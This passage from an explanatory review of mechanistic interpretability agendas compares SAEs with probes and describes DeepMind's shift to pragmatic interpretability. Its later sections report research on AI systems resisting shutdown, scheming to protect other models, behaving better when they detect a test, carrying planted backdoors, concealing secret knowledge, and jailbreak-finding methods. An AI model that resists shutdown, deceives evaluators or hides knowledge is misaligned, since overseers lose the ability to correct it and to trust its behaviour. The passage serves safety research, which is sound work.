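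Several ideas address doubts about whether SAEs find real features. In a larger SAE, a mathematics feature may split into narrower ones, such as topology in a mathematical context, and a physics feature may split to give topology in a physical context. One project is to check whether the difference between "mathematics" and "topology in mathematics" is the same direction as the difference between "physics" and "topology in physics". If so, the SAE has missed a simpler description, in which topology is one feature that combines with either subject. Another project is to show that the features belong to the model and aren't just patterns in the SAE's training text.

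The theoretical ideas were also new. Some concerned singular learning theory, which relates the simplicity of a trained network to how many settings of its weights perform equally well. The team hoped the theory might eventually help split networks into parts that people can understand.

Some older goals also remained. One is to write ordinary code for every rule researchers can find in a tiny language model trained on children's stories, then compare the code's performance with the model's. Another is to finish the work *Zoom In* began, by describing every feature and connection in AlexNet, an influential image model from 2012.

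Apollo Research is a safety organisation, but only two of the 46 ideas mention a safety use. One is to find out whether SAEs can detect a backdoor in a very small model without examples of the trigger, which is close to what Casper had asked for. The other is to run SAEs more efficiently, partly so that people can monitor a model for safety-related features. The list also includes a public benchmark for SAEs, but it is meant to compare their quality, not to test whether they help engineers.

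*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review by Bereska and Gavves, puts much more emphasis on safety. It distinguishes mechanistic interpretability from other approaches by the field's strong safety motivation and its aim of specifying a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as in pseudocode. Together with Apollo's list, the review suggests that researchers in 2024, like Nanda in 2022, still saw safety as a reason for the work much more often than they chose projects about it.

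### Common ground and disagreements

| Agenda | Main priority | Behaviours named |
|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues, 2020 | Features and small circuits | Recognising curves, dog heads and cars |
| Elhage and colleagues, 2022 | Controlling or undoing superposition | Deception, manipulation |
| Räuker and colleagues, 2022 | Tools that engineers can use, with benchmarks to test them | Deception, hidden knowledge, offensive text |
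| Casper, 2023 | Practical tests; within mechanistic work, automated hypotheses | Deception, backdoors |
| Olah, 2023 | Superposition, then larger structures | Lying, manipulation |
| Apollo Research, 2024 | SAEs and transcoders, judging by the number of ideas | The Mary-and-John task, arithmetic, backdoors |

Both sides thought reverse engineering a network would be valuable if it worked. Räuker and colleagues called it ambitious but included it among their recommendations for future research. Deception was the most common worry, but the agendas contained few experiments on it. The closest substitutes were experiments with planted flaws or backdoors.

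Everyone also recognised that human experts could not examine large models by hand, but they disagreed about what to do instead. Casper wanted computers to generate the explanations, while Räuker and colleagues wanted people to screen explanations rather than produce them. Olah hoped that larger structures would keep the work within human reach. He pointed out that people who use one AI system to check another have to decide whether to trust the checker. He accepted that human analysis might not be enough, and said his team would embrace automation in that case.

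## What does the 2025 multi-author review ask for, and what have later reviews added?

Critics and practitioners of mechanistic interpretability wrote the 2025 review together. Its 29 authors, from 18 organisations, include Nanda, three researchers at Anthropic, and Casper, who had argued that the field neglected practical tests. Lee Sharkey of Apollo Research ran the project and combined the authors' views. All the authors helped write or edit parts of the text. Schmidt Sciences paid for the work and commented on it at several stages.

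Sharkey and colleagues warn in the January preprint that their synthesis need not reflect any individual author's views. A problem's inclusion is therefore good evidence that researchers were discussing it, but weaker evidence that all 29 authors thought it important.

The journal version of September 2025 keeps the preprint's structure and most of its text, but its authors are more doubtful about full reverse engineering, the aim of explaining a network's computation nearly completely. They added a warning that the field may never achieve this because large networks may be too hard to understand. Even a method that split a network correctly might produce parts too numerous or too complex to be useful. The preprint's conclusion mentions the field's "ambitious goals", and the journal version adds "if they can be achieved".

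Two other changes point the same way. Sharkey and colleagues now call for very different methods of splitting networks into parts, and they have expanded their criticism of "streetlight interpretability", which means studying whatever is easiest to study. Their complaint in the preprint was about simple tasks, but in the journal version it also covers easy models, and they write that much of the field's work so far arguably fits the description.

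### Splitting a network into parts

The longest part of the review is about methods. A researcher can start from a human concept and look for the part of the network that represents it, for example by training a probe, or start from the network's parts and work out what each one does, which is called reverse engineering. The authors think reverse engineering is necessary because networks may rely on things that nobody would think to look for. For example, some image models identified fish partly by the fingers of the people holding them.

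The 2025 review divides reverse engineering into three steps: splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. If a description fails its test, researchers have to change either the description or the way they split the network.

Most of the review's criticism concerns how researchers split networks into parts. Attention heads, like neurons, often respond to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to span several layers. Older statistical methods, such as principal component analysis, can't find more directions than an activation has dimensions, so they can't undo superposition. Researchers therefore turned to SAEs and related methods, but Sharkey and colleagues list eight problems with these methods.

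SAEs are inaccurate. Researchers measure how much an SAE misses by replacing a model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and letting the model continue. When Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4 in 2024 with a 16-million-feature SAE, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. A bigger SAE would make smaller errors, but in the extreme case it would have a separate feature for every example, which would explain nothing. SAEs also require a lot of computation, since each one usually has more parameters than the layer it describes.

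SAEs also rest on some doubtful assumptions. They treat every feature as a direction, but researchers have found models with some features that aren't directions. They treat features as an unordered collection, although features' relative positions seem to carry meaning. Their training penalizes using many features at once, on the assumption that fewer are easier to understand, but a strong enough penalty can split one sensible feature into many narrow ones.

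An SAE may also lack a feature for the concept that someone needs. Kissane and colleagues found that SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations had them. The features therefore depend heavily on the SAE's training text, even though researchers hoped the method would find the network's own basic units. It is also unclear how to apply SAEs to representations spread over several attention heads or layers.

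The most fundamental objection is that SAEs describe activations without explaining how the weights compute them. In the earlier example, a "Texas" feature was active before the model answered "Austin", but researchers need further experiments to find out how the weights turned that feature into the answer.

The authors conclude that the field needs better theory. Researchers still have no satisfactory definition of a feature, and they don't know whether superposition accurately describes networks or is only a useful way to think about them. They have also studied how networks store features in superposition much more than how networks compute with them. The authors suggest looking for answers in theories of why networks do well on examples they haven't seen, though none has yet produced a practical way to split a network into parts.

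It also suggests that researchers could avoid the problem by splitting the weights directly, or that developers could train models that are easier to split from the start. Many attempts at such training have made models less capable and still left some superposition.

### Describing the parts and testing the descriptions

A description can cover what makes a part active, what the part does to the rest of the network, or preferably both. The simplest method is to read the examples on which the part is most active, but this can be badly misleading. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people top examples for the same directions in BERT, an early Google language model, taken from different collections of text. People gave the directions very different meanings depending on the collection. Researchers can even find plausible meanings for directions picked arbitrarily.

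Experiments that change part of a model and measure the effect give stronger evidence. But each one usually requires running the model again, which takes too much compute for millions of SAE features, and the faster substitutes are approximate.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning doesn't always match the computation that produces the answer. Sharkey and colleagues suggest using a model's internals to check its written reasoning or to train it to reason more faithfully.

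They write that researchers have commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions, which was also Räuker and colleagues' complaint in 2022. They propose several tests of an explanation:

- Predict how active the part will be on new inputs, or what will happen if someone switches it off.
- Predict or explain the model's unusual failures.
- Replace the part with a handmade one that works as the explanation claims.
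- Try the method on a small network whose workings are known because people set its weights by hand.
- Use the explanation to do something practical, such as repairing a faulty classifier.
- Do this at least as well as the best alternative method, on a realistic task that nobody picked to suit the explanation.

The review describes the last test as the most demanding. Few researchers had tried it, and existing tools had not been consistently useful when they did.

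Shared resources would make testing easier. Biologists study a few species, such as fruit flies, in depth and check new results against what they already know, but interpretability researchers have not agreed on equivalent networks. Ideally these would be open, need little compute and be typical of other models, with public training data and several copies trained from different random starting points. The review also calls for benchmarks with known answers, which researchers can build by turning a simple program into network weights. It warns that people who study only small standard networks may make correct findings that have no practical value.

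Circuit research shows how a weakness in one step affects the next. A researcher chooses the task, but the network may not treat it as a single task. Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that a circuit can match a model well on average but badly on individual examples. Suppose a model prefers the right answer by 3 points on each of two sentences, while the circuit prefers it by 5 points on one and 1 on the other. The averages agree, but the circuit is off by 2 points on each sentence.

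For this reason, Sharkey and colleagues don't think that automating the whole current process would produce satisfactory explanations. Casper had wanted safety researchers doing mechanistic work to concentrate on automation. The review supports more automation, but only alongside better methods.

### What each use would require

The second part of the review is about how much understanding each practical use requires. Some uses require understanding only a few parts of a network and a narrow range of inputs. Others require understanding the whole network, all its possible inputs, or how it develops during training.

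**Testing for unsafe reasoning** is one of the least demanding uses. Evaluators who see only a model's outputs may miss deception, so the authors want them to look for internal signs too. Even a crude detector that can't distinguish a model that is deceiving someone from one that is reading about deception could help, because it could flag both for a person to investigate. Researchers don't yet know how to tell whether such a detector covers every worrying kind of reasoning. The authors think this use may be particularly important because most other machine-learning research concentrates on changing outputs, and hardly any of it examines how models reach them.

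**Monitoring a model in use** could rely on similar detectors. A more ambitious version would flag any action a model takes for abnormal reasons, even if nobody can describe the reasons. That would require better ways to split networks into mechanisms, because monitors would have to identify which mechanisms were at work, and SAEs only identify which features are active.

Researchers can already **find harmful behaviour before release**. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that chat models depend on a single direction in their activations to refuse harmful requests. Lin and colleagues then searched for prompts that reduced activity along this direction, which may be a more efficient way to find prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Better ways to trace an output back to particular words in the prompt would also help human testers.

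**Controlling a model** ranges from easy to very hard. Simple methods can steer a model with moderate success. Removing dangerous knowledge is harder because researchers must isolate the mechanisms that hold it, which may overlap with others. Methods that changed activations had not yet matched other removal methods. Editing a fact is harder still because researchers must know how to change it without disturbing anything else.

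The review also calls for research on how fine-tuning, or further training, changes a model. Existing studies suggest it makes mostly shallow changes, so people may be able to undo safety training with little effort. Better model diffing, which compares models before and after fine-tuning, would help developers find unwanted effects.

**Predicting behaviour in new situations** is harder the stronger the prediction is. Olah's goal of showing that a model will never deliberately misbehave would require much better ways to split networks into parts and to describe those parts. Basic descriptions might be enough for a narrower claim, such as that no part relates to biological weapons. The most ambitious goal is a mathematical proof that a model behaves as required on every input of a given kind. So far researchers have proved, with great difficulty, limits on the accuracy of a one-layer transformer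 on an artificial task.

**Predicting new abilities** requires methods that track how mechanisms change during training. Most current methods explain how a model produces a single token, but many abilities involve a long series of steps.

**Improving models** could mean skipping unnecessary computation, choosing better training data or making better small copies of large models. Researchers would first have to know which parts of a model contribute to which abilities.

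**Learning from models** already works in some cases. Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, and taught them to top grandmasters. The main obstacle is a shortage of people who understand machine learning, interpretability and the subject the model has learned.

**Showing users a model's internals**, perhaps on a dashboard beside a chatbot's answers, could help them decide when to trust the model. The display would be only as reliable as the features it shows, so this use depends on solving the problems with interpretability methods.

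Nearly all these uses also depend on whether results carry over to other models. Most research had covered only three model families, one for images and two for text, and future systems may have different designs.

### Proof of usefulness, and care with claims

In the third part, Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability has produced few tools that make the most advanced AI systems safer in practice. They attribute this partly to a lack of agreement on the field's goals and how to measure success. They ask researchers to compare interpretability with other methods in every application to safety. The philosopher Maya Krishnan has made the related objection that treating interpretability as the goal mistakes one possible solution for the problem.

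But the authors don't insist that interpretability beat rival methods straight away. A method that comes close may improve later, and may be useful in combination with others. This standard allows for early research, but it makes failure hard to recognise, because they don't specify how close a method must come or how long it has to catch up.

The 2025 review describes several possible uses for mechanistic interpretability in law and regulation. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess risks and report incidents. Examining a model's internals could help developers find dangerous abilities and work out what caused an incident. EU data-protection law also gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. But existing policies rarely specify how anyone would use knowledge of a model's mechanisms, and the review expects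 this to be hard until researchers solve more of the technical problems.

"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" also asks researchers to present their results carefully. Companies fund much of the work, publish selectively and often have a financial interest in the conclusions. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told a UK House of Lords committee that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem in AI models. The paper calls this false and cites it as an example of people using modest progress to lobby against regulation.

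### The behaviours it names

The review names about 17 model behaviours as worth studying. This count includes behaviours that the authors want people to detect, predict or change, but not tasks mentioned only as examples of past research. Another reader might combine or split some of them.

| Concern | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Deception and tests | Deceiving users; deliberately doing badly on a test; making use of knowledge about its own situation; feigning qualities in order to pass a test; sabotage |
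| Misleading answers | Telling users what they already believe (sycophancy); making up facts; giving reasons that don't match the computation |
| Unusual or hostile inputs | Refusing harmful requests; giving in to prompts that get round its safeguards; responding to a backdoor trigger; failing on inputs designed to confuse it; relying on biases or shortcuts |
| Knowledge and abilities | Explaining how to make biological weapons or illegal drugs; reproducing memorised text; regaining an ability that fine-tuning had hidden |
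| Agents | Acting on internal goals across many situations |

Most of these get no more than a clause or two. One sentence covers deception, deliberate underperformance, sycophancy and a model's knowledge of its own situation. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that interpretability could reveal the mechanisms behind such behaviours, but they don't propose a model to study, an experiment to run or a standard for success.

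The review goes into the most detail about methods, which take up 18 pages of the journal version, compared with eight for uses of interpretability and three for social and institutional problems. It lists 19 problems with just four methods: eight with SAEs and their relatives, six with finding circuits, three with interpreting a component from the examples that activate it most, and two with probes. The review offers plenty of starting points for improving SAEs, but a researcher who wanted to study sycophancy would have to design their own project.

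### Can 29 authors rank problems?

"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" aims to discuss which directions the field might benefit most from prioritising, but it doesn't rank the problems. It calls splitting networks into parts a central problem, describes tests for unsafe reasoning as a potentially important use of interpretability, and recommends pursuing scientific and practical goals together. It doesn't explain what a researcher should do when these compete for time.

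The review does explain which problems depend on which others, so readers can partly rank them. Starting with either better ways to split networks or tests for unsafe reasoning would be consistent with the review. Better ways to split networks would help with detecting abnormal reasoning, removing knowledge and making strong predictions, while tests for unsafe reasoning don't have to wait for better methods.

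A large group can agree that a problem exists more easily than it can agree on how important the problem is. Even a vote might not produce a clear ranking. Suppose a third of the authors ranked splitting networks first, monitoring second and benchmarks third. Another third preferred monitoring, then benchmarks, then splitting, and the rest preferred benchmarks, then splitting, then monitoring. Two thirds would then prefer splitting to monitoring, two thirds monitoring to benchmarks, and two thirds benchmarks to splitting. Published votes would still have shown readers where the authors agreed and how strongly they differed.

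The review doesn't rank its problems, which makes it less useful to a funder with a limited budget or a student with three months. Nanda's 2022 list gave rough grades and time estimates. The review is also harder to judge in hindsight, because almost any later advance will match something in it. But the lack of a ranking allowed it to be broader, since a promising problem didn't need majority support to be included. Several of its contributors, including Nanda and Lindsey, have since stated clearer priorities in their own teams' agendas.

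### Can anyone act on the findings?

Academic researchers have also become more specific about how to judge findings. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) reports that Orgad and colleagues (2026) argue that the field needs to judge findings by whether people can act on them, and that few findings have so far led to concrete performance improvements. The 2025 review treats practical usefulness as one of several tests of an explanation.

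Aghzal and colleagues applied this standard to an AI agent that browses websites. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, and they gave it a list of the available actions for each page. Of 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, the agent tried to type in a search box that was not listed, although it could have clicked on "Shop".

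A probe could predict these errors before the model wrote anything, with a score of 0.80, where guessing would score 0.5. Steering the model along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions but spoiled 7% of the valid ones. At those rates, steering would correct about 277 of every 1,000 actions and spoil about 47.

The search for a circuit was much less successful. The best combination of changes to attention heads and MLP layers corrected only 8.9% of the errors, and no interpretable features in existing SAEs explained them. One reason is that circuit methods usually compare two prompts that differ in a single respect. When the researchers removed the valid action that the agent had chosen, it invented an action in only 38% of cases, and the two versions of the task then diverged too much to compare.

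Steering was therefore the easiest result to act on, though it explained very little. It lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions. Researchers who judged findings only by immediate usefulness would prefer steering to an explanation of the errors. This loss of effect suggests that they should also ask whether a fix keeps working when conditions change, which an explanation might help them predict.

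### Evaluation first

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a large group can name a top priority. This review of interpretability for AI safety, which appeared in November 2026, lists evaluation methods and safety benchmarks as the field's most pressing open problems. Two of its 27 authors, Mor Geva and Stella Biderman, also worked on the 2025 review. Barez, Wu and colleagues argue that many researchers assume understanding a model makes it safer, but that hardly anyone has tested this.

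Researchers measure success in incompatible ways, so it is often hard to compare an improved SAE with an improved way of finding circuits. Barez and colleagues propose judging all methods on five qualities: faithful attribution, completeness, stability, causal validity and how well people can understand the result. Nobody has yet turned these into shared benchmarks. The authors suggest starting with artificial tasks and small models whose mechanisms are known, along with tests of factual recall, reasoning and safety-relevant behaviour.

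The correct explanation of a network that nobody designed by hand is hard to establish. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn group operations, mathematical rules for combining things such as rotations. A year later, Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found gaps in both and offered a broader account. Since researchers have revised the explanation of such small networks twice, a benchmark based on today's best explanation of a large model could score a wrong answer as correct.

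Barez and colleagues also explain why testing outputs isn't enough. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a tester who used only 2023 prompts would not have seen it. MacDiarmid and colleagues then found that simple probes could predict when the models would misbehave, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is strong evidence that examining a model's internals can reveal faults that ordinary tests miss. However, the probes did not remove the fault, and because the researchers had planted it, the result doesn't show how well probes would detect one that arose by accident.

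The 2026 review also warns about tools that replace part of a model with a simpler imitation, as SAEs and transcoders do. The imitation can produce the same output by a different computation, so the original model may have a circuit for deception even if researchers find none in the imitation. Barez and colleagues therefore want researchers to report exactly what they searched, for example only the components that scored in the top 10% for importance.

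Newer model designs also make experiments harder to interpret. Many current models contain groups of specialised components called experts, and use only a few of them for each input. When researchers change an activation in one layer, the model may use different experts in later layers. It is then hard to tell whether the original change or the switch in experts affected the output.

Like the 2025 reviewers, Barez and colleagues want comparisons with simpler methods. They report that carefully written instructions often control a model better than changes to its internals do. They argue that before investing heavily in interpretability, funders should estimate how much safety it would add compared with other uses of the money.

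They don't rank the field's main research styles or say how to divide resources among them. For people who want safety improvements soon, they recommend pragmatic interpretability, the approach that Google DeepMind's team adopted in 2025. They recommend full reverse engineering for those whose long-term aim is to guarantee that a model has no harmful behaviour.

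## What does Google DeepMind's agenda recommend, and why did it change?

In April 2024, the Google DeepMind interpretability team's two main goals were to train SAEs on larger models and to do more basic research on SAEs themselves. By December 2025, it had given up the goal of near-complete reverse engineering and was urging other researchers to do the same. It now chooses problems by how much it expects solving them to help with safety, and tests its progress on measurable tasks. It calls this approach pragmatic interpretability.

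The Google DeepMind team explained the change in two posts on 1 December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* covers the method and the reasons for it, and *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?* covers what to study. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) The team separated the two because it thought readers could accept the method and still disagree about the topics.

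Nanda, who leads the team, had already given up hope of fully reverse engineering models some months earlier, when Robert Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025. In Wiblin's summary, picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should still help if developers combine interpretability with other safety methods.

### How the method works

A focused project starts from a theory of change, an account of the steps by which research would lead to a desired outcome. In the team's main example, the outcome is that developers can find out how safe a future model is. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so one useful step is to stop models acting differently when tested. The team calls a step like this a North Star.

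Researchers can't try this on models that don't exist yet, so they choose a proxy task, something measurable they can do with today's models instead. Here, the proxy task is to find a current model that behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested, and to try to remove the difference.

A proxy task is good if succeeding at it would convince the researcher that they had made progress towards the North Star. Lowering an SAE's reconstruction error, which the team worked on in 2024, doesn't meet this standard. Even a sensible proxy can mislead. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every lie the model tells without writing such a statement. The team therefore wants researchers to keep looking for ways in which someone could succeed at the task without getting closer to the real goal.

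The next step is to try the simplest techniques, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, steering the model or training a probe. Researchers should develop a new method only when these fail, and then compare it with them. The team does not object to a complicated method if it outperforms the simpler ones.

Exploratory projects start from curiosity instead. The team recommends beginning in a setting likely to stay useful, meaning one that resembles future systems in important ways and could help with safety for several reasons. Deception by a model already in use is one example. The researcher sets a time limit in advance, for which DeepMind aims for two weeks, and then looks for a proxy task that confirms what they have found. The team advises anyone who wants to continue without such a task to set a second limit and not extend the project again.

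The task used to confirm a finding should make sense to someone who knows nothing about interpretability. For example, the team would be more impressed if steering with a vector increased how often a model blackmails people than if an SAE feature had a plausible label and some effect on the model.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* includes a case that counts against the two-week limit. Researchers supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic spent a month or two studying what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. They had no clear goal, but eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character. The DeepMind team accepts that starting with a proxy task might have led nowhere. It thinks Lindsey's group can explore more freely because it has good judgement and early access to new models, which most readers don't have.

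In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the two posts, Nanda (2025) said his team chooses topics by filtering problems in three steps. It starts with problems it thinks are essential to AGI going well, keeps those that suit interpretability researchers, and then keeps those it can study on today's models. He said the last group had grown a lot within a year because models had improved.

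### Why the team changed course

The agenda changed partly because models had begun to show the behaviours that safety researchers worried about. By 2025, researchers could study models that cheated at their tasks or detected that they were being tested.

The team was also disappointed with progress on reverse engineering, including its own. SAEs still left large errors. Experiments were hard to interpret because a model's components still compensated for one another, as other heads did for the name-mover heads in GPT-2 Small. Models had started to write long chains of reasoning and use tools, and most existing techniques worked poorly on both.

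Timing also influenced the change. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and takes seriously the possibility that AGI will arrive within two to five. It says it would favour frequent tests of progress even if AGI were 20 years away, though someone confident that AGI was that far off would have less reason to hurry.

### SAEs compared with simple probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team reasoned that if SAEs were going to be useful for ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. They chose the task of detecting prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful.

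They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other collections. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, text meant to get round a model's safeguards. The test prompts used jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding sentence in capital letters.

The team had expected SAE probes to generalise better because it assumed that harmful intent was a combination of a few simpler concepts. If so, a probe restricted to a few SAE features would detect those concepts rather than accidental patterns in the training data.

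Instead, an ordinary probe on the raw activations did better, scoring about 0.999 out of 1 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

Another experiment suggested one cause. The team trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. The probe's score fell by less than 0.002 on the training prompts but by 0.04 to 0.05 on the unfamiliar ones, so the SAE had lost information that the probe needed to generalise.

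SAEs did help prepare the experiment. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before comparing the probes. This also improved the ordinary probe, so the comparison slightly understates the value of SAEs.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison and found that simple methods could match SAEs, including at finding flaws in datasets. A follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, adds that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks. This support is useful but not fully independent, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both studies.

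The shortage of clear successes elsewhere persuaded Smith and colleagues to give basic SAE research a lower priority. They did not think their experiment alone justified the change. They could not tell whether the SAEs had failed to learn the concept of harmful intent or the model had no such simple concept. The task also suits probes, which learn from labelled examples of exactly what the researcher wants to find. The team still considers SAEs valuable for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

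### A model that resisted shutdown

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. In 2025, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigated whether Gemini 2.5 Pro did this to preserve itself or for a more ordinary reason.

The researchers gave Gemini a series of maths problems and asked it to submit all the answers at the end. When it requested the third problem, a message warned that the next request would shut it down. They counted a run as compliant only if Gemini made that request immediately. Trying to submit its answers early and disabling the shutdown script both counted as non-compliance.

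| What the researchers told the model | Runs | Complied |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 1,000 | 7% |
| It might get a shutdown message and must allow it | 1,000 | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 1,000 | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 1,000 | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 1,000 | 100% |

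The researchers based the third version on Gemini's written reasoning. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the advance warning, it had written that it needed to finish the task or save its work. They also told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes done nothing, treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

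Google DeepMind concluded that conflicting instructions explained the resistance. It said this environment provides little evidence of a survival drive, but did not rule one out. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%. Gemini's reasoning often described the shutdown as possibly a trick or part of the puzzle, so Gemini may not have treated the threat as real.

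Palisade's own clearer instructions worked less well, reducing resistance without eliminating it. In a later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, Palisade also found that wording mattered. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions.

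A reader of the DeepMind post objected that the confused model was still reasoning in a worrying way. It had reasoned that shutdown would stop it from achieving its goal, and the same reasoning would apply to many other goals. On this view, the clearer instructions overrode the reasoning but did not remove it. The experiment can't settle this, because the model would comply with clear instructions under either explanation.

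The DeepMind team also saw the study as an argument for simple methods. The team had planned to look inside the model only if reading its reasoning and changing the prompt didn't work, but those methods worked.

### Steering against evaluation awareness

The team's leading example of useful work came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic gave it 100 invented scenarios designed to prompt it to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. The model never misbehaved, but in over 80% of the scenarios it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

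Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how researchers then tried to suppress this evaluation awareness. In one version they recorded the model's activations at the end of two prompts, "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They subtracted the second set from the first to get a vector v, and changed the activations h at every position in the text:

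h′ = h − cv

Here c sets the strength of the change. The subtraction was meant to move the model away from treating the scenario as fictional.

Anthropic tried 14 vectors, four from pairs of prompts and ten from SAE features. All of them made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it begin to misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. Most vectors produced rates of 1–5% or zero. Ten random SAE features of the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so the increase wasn't simply the result of disturbing the model.

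*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the rate as roughly 8%, the top of this range, and concludes that the tests had been measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend). Anthropic concluded more cautiously that evaluation awareness explained part of the model's apparent improvement. Even with the most effective vector, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than the older Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios. Steering raised misbehaviour from zero to one or a few cases in 50 in a test about sabotaging research, and had no effect in a test about financial crime.

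The DeepMind team stresses that a vector from a single pair of prompts worked best, despite the effort researchers had put into SAEs. But Anthropic had also used an SAE to compare the model at different stages of training, and found that features for fake and fictional content had become more active on such tests. In longer simulated conversations, one of those features was among the two vectors that increased the widest range of bad behaviour. This fits the DeepMind team's view that SAEs are better for discovery than for controlling a concept researchers already have in mind.

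### Scheming or confusion?

The first target in the companion post is to explain why a model misbehaved. Suppose a model adds a security flaw to the code that monitors it. If it was scheming, the developer needs to raise the alarm and may have to persuade others to take drastic action. If it was confused, the developer still needs to fix it, but the flaw isn't evidence of hostile aims. Success would be an explanation rigorous enough to convince the people who decide how to respond. The shutdown study was a first attempt at an easier case.

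The team argues that explaining one action is more tractable than proving a whole model aligned. Olah had hoped for such a proof, but a single overlooked mechanism could make it wrong. The team thinks interpretability is good at finding the main influences on a model's behaviour but poor at giving complete or precise accounts of it. To explain one action, researchers need only enough evidence to choose between a few specific explanations. In the shutdown study, these included a strong survival drive and confusion about priorities. Only the survival drive should have caused some resistance even after the instructions were clear, especially when the model was about to be wiped. The researchers could test this without tracing any circuits.

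Google DeepMind summarises the aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". The argument for this aim holds for incidents that someone has already noticed, but the team acknowledges that it doesn't help with a model that seems aligned and may be deceiving everyone. Ruling out even one suspected motive can be difficult, since the shutdown study did not rule out a mild preference for survival.

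Later research shows why each incident needs its own investigation. *Gram* (2026), a DeepMind study, placed Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that gave them a reason to commit sabotage. It found misbehaviour in about 2–3% of runs and attributed many of these cases to overeagerness. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports another DeepMind finding, that scheming almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the model's goal. But the same article covers a study from Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which models disabled the shutdown of other models even though the prompts contained no such language.

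### Tests and secrets

Researchers studying evaluation awareness want to know how a model would behave if it did not recognise the test. Anthropic's steering experiment is the main example. Researchers can also train a model to behave differently in tests, so that they know the right answer in advance. Hua describes doing this in *Tim Hua's Shortform*. Success would mean that a model behaves in tests as it would in real use. The hard part is showing that the steering removed only the awareness of being tested and didn't itself push the model towards misbehaviour.

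The DeepMind team expects that making tests more realistic will eventually stop working, because models will detect that they are being tested. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests much more often than earlier models and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. So far, this has had only modest effects on its behaviour.

Another target is knowledge that a model has but won't reveal. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. For example, one model gave advice suited to a woman but said it had no information about the user's gender. A second, weaker model then used different techniques to try to guess the secret.

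The most effective techniques didn't use the model's internals. One was prefilling, in which the researcher writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. SAEs also helped, but less, as did a method that reads likely output words from the model's middle layers. The experiment counted a correct guess as success. In practice, success would mean reliably extracting what a model is hiding, which is harder to confirm when nobody knows the secret beforehand.

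Deliberately trained secrets may also be unusually easy to find. Training on a small, narrow dataset can leave obvious traces in a model's activations, so Cywiński and colleagues mixed in at least ten times as much unrelated conversation. The DeepMind team has a similar reservation about an earlier exercise in which researchers searched for a hidden goal that others had trained into a model. The searchers had the training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents, so some successful approaches were little more than sophisticated text search.

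### Written reasoning and comparisons between models

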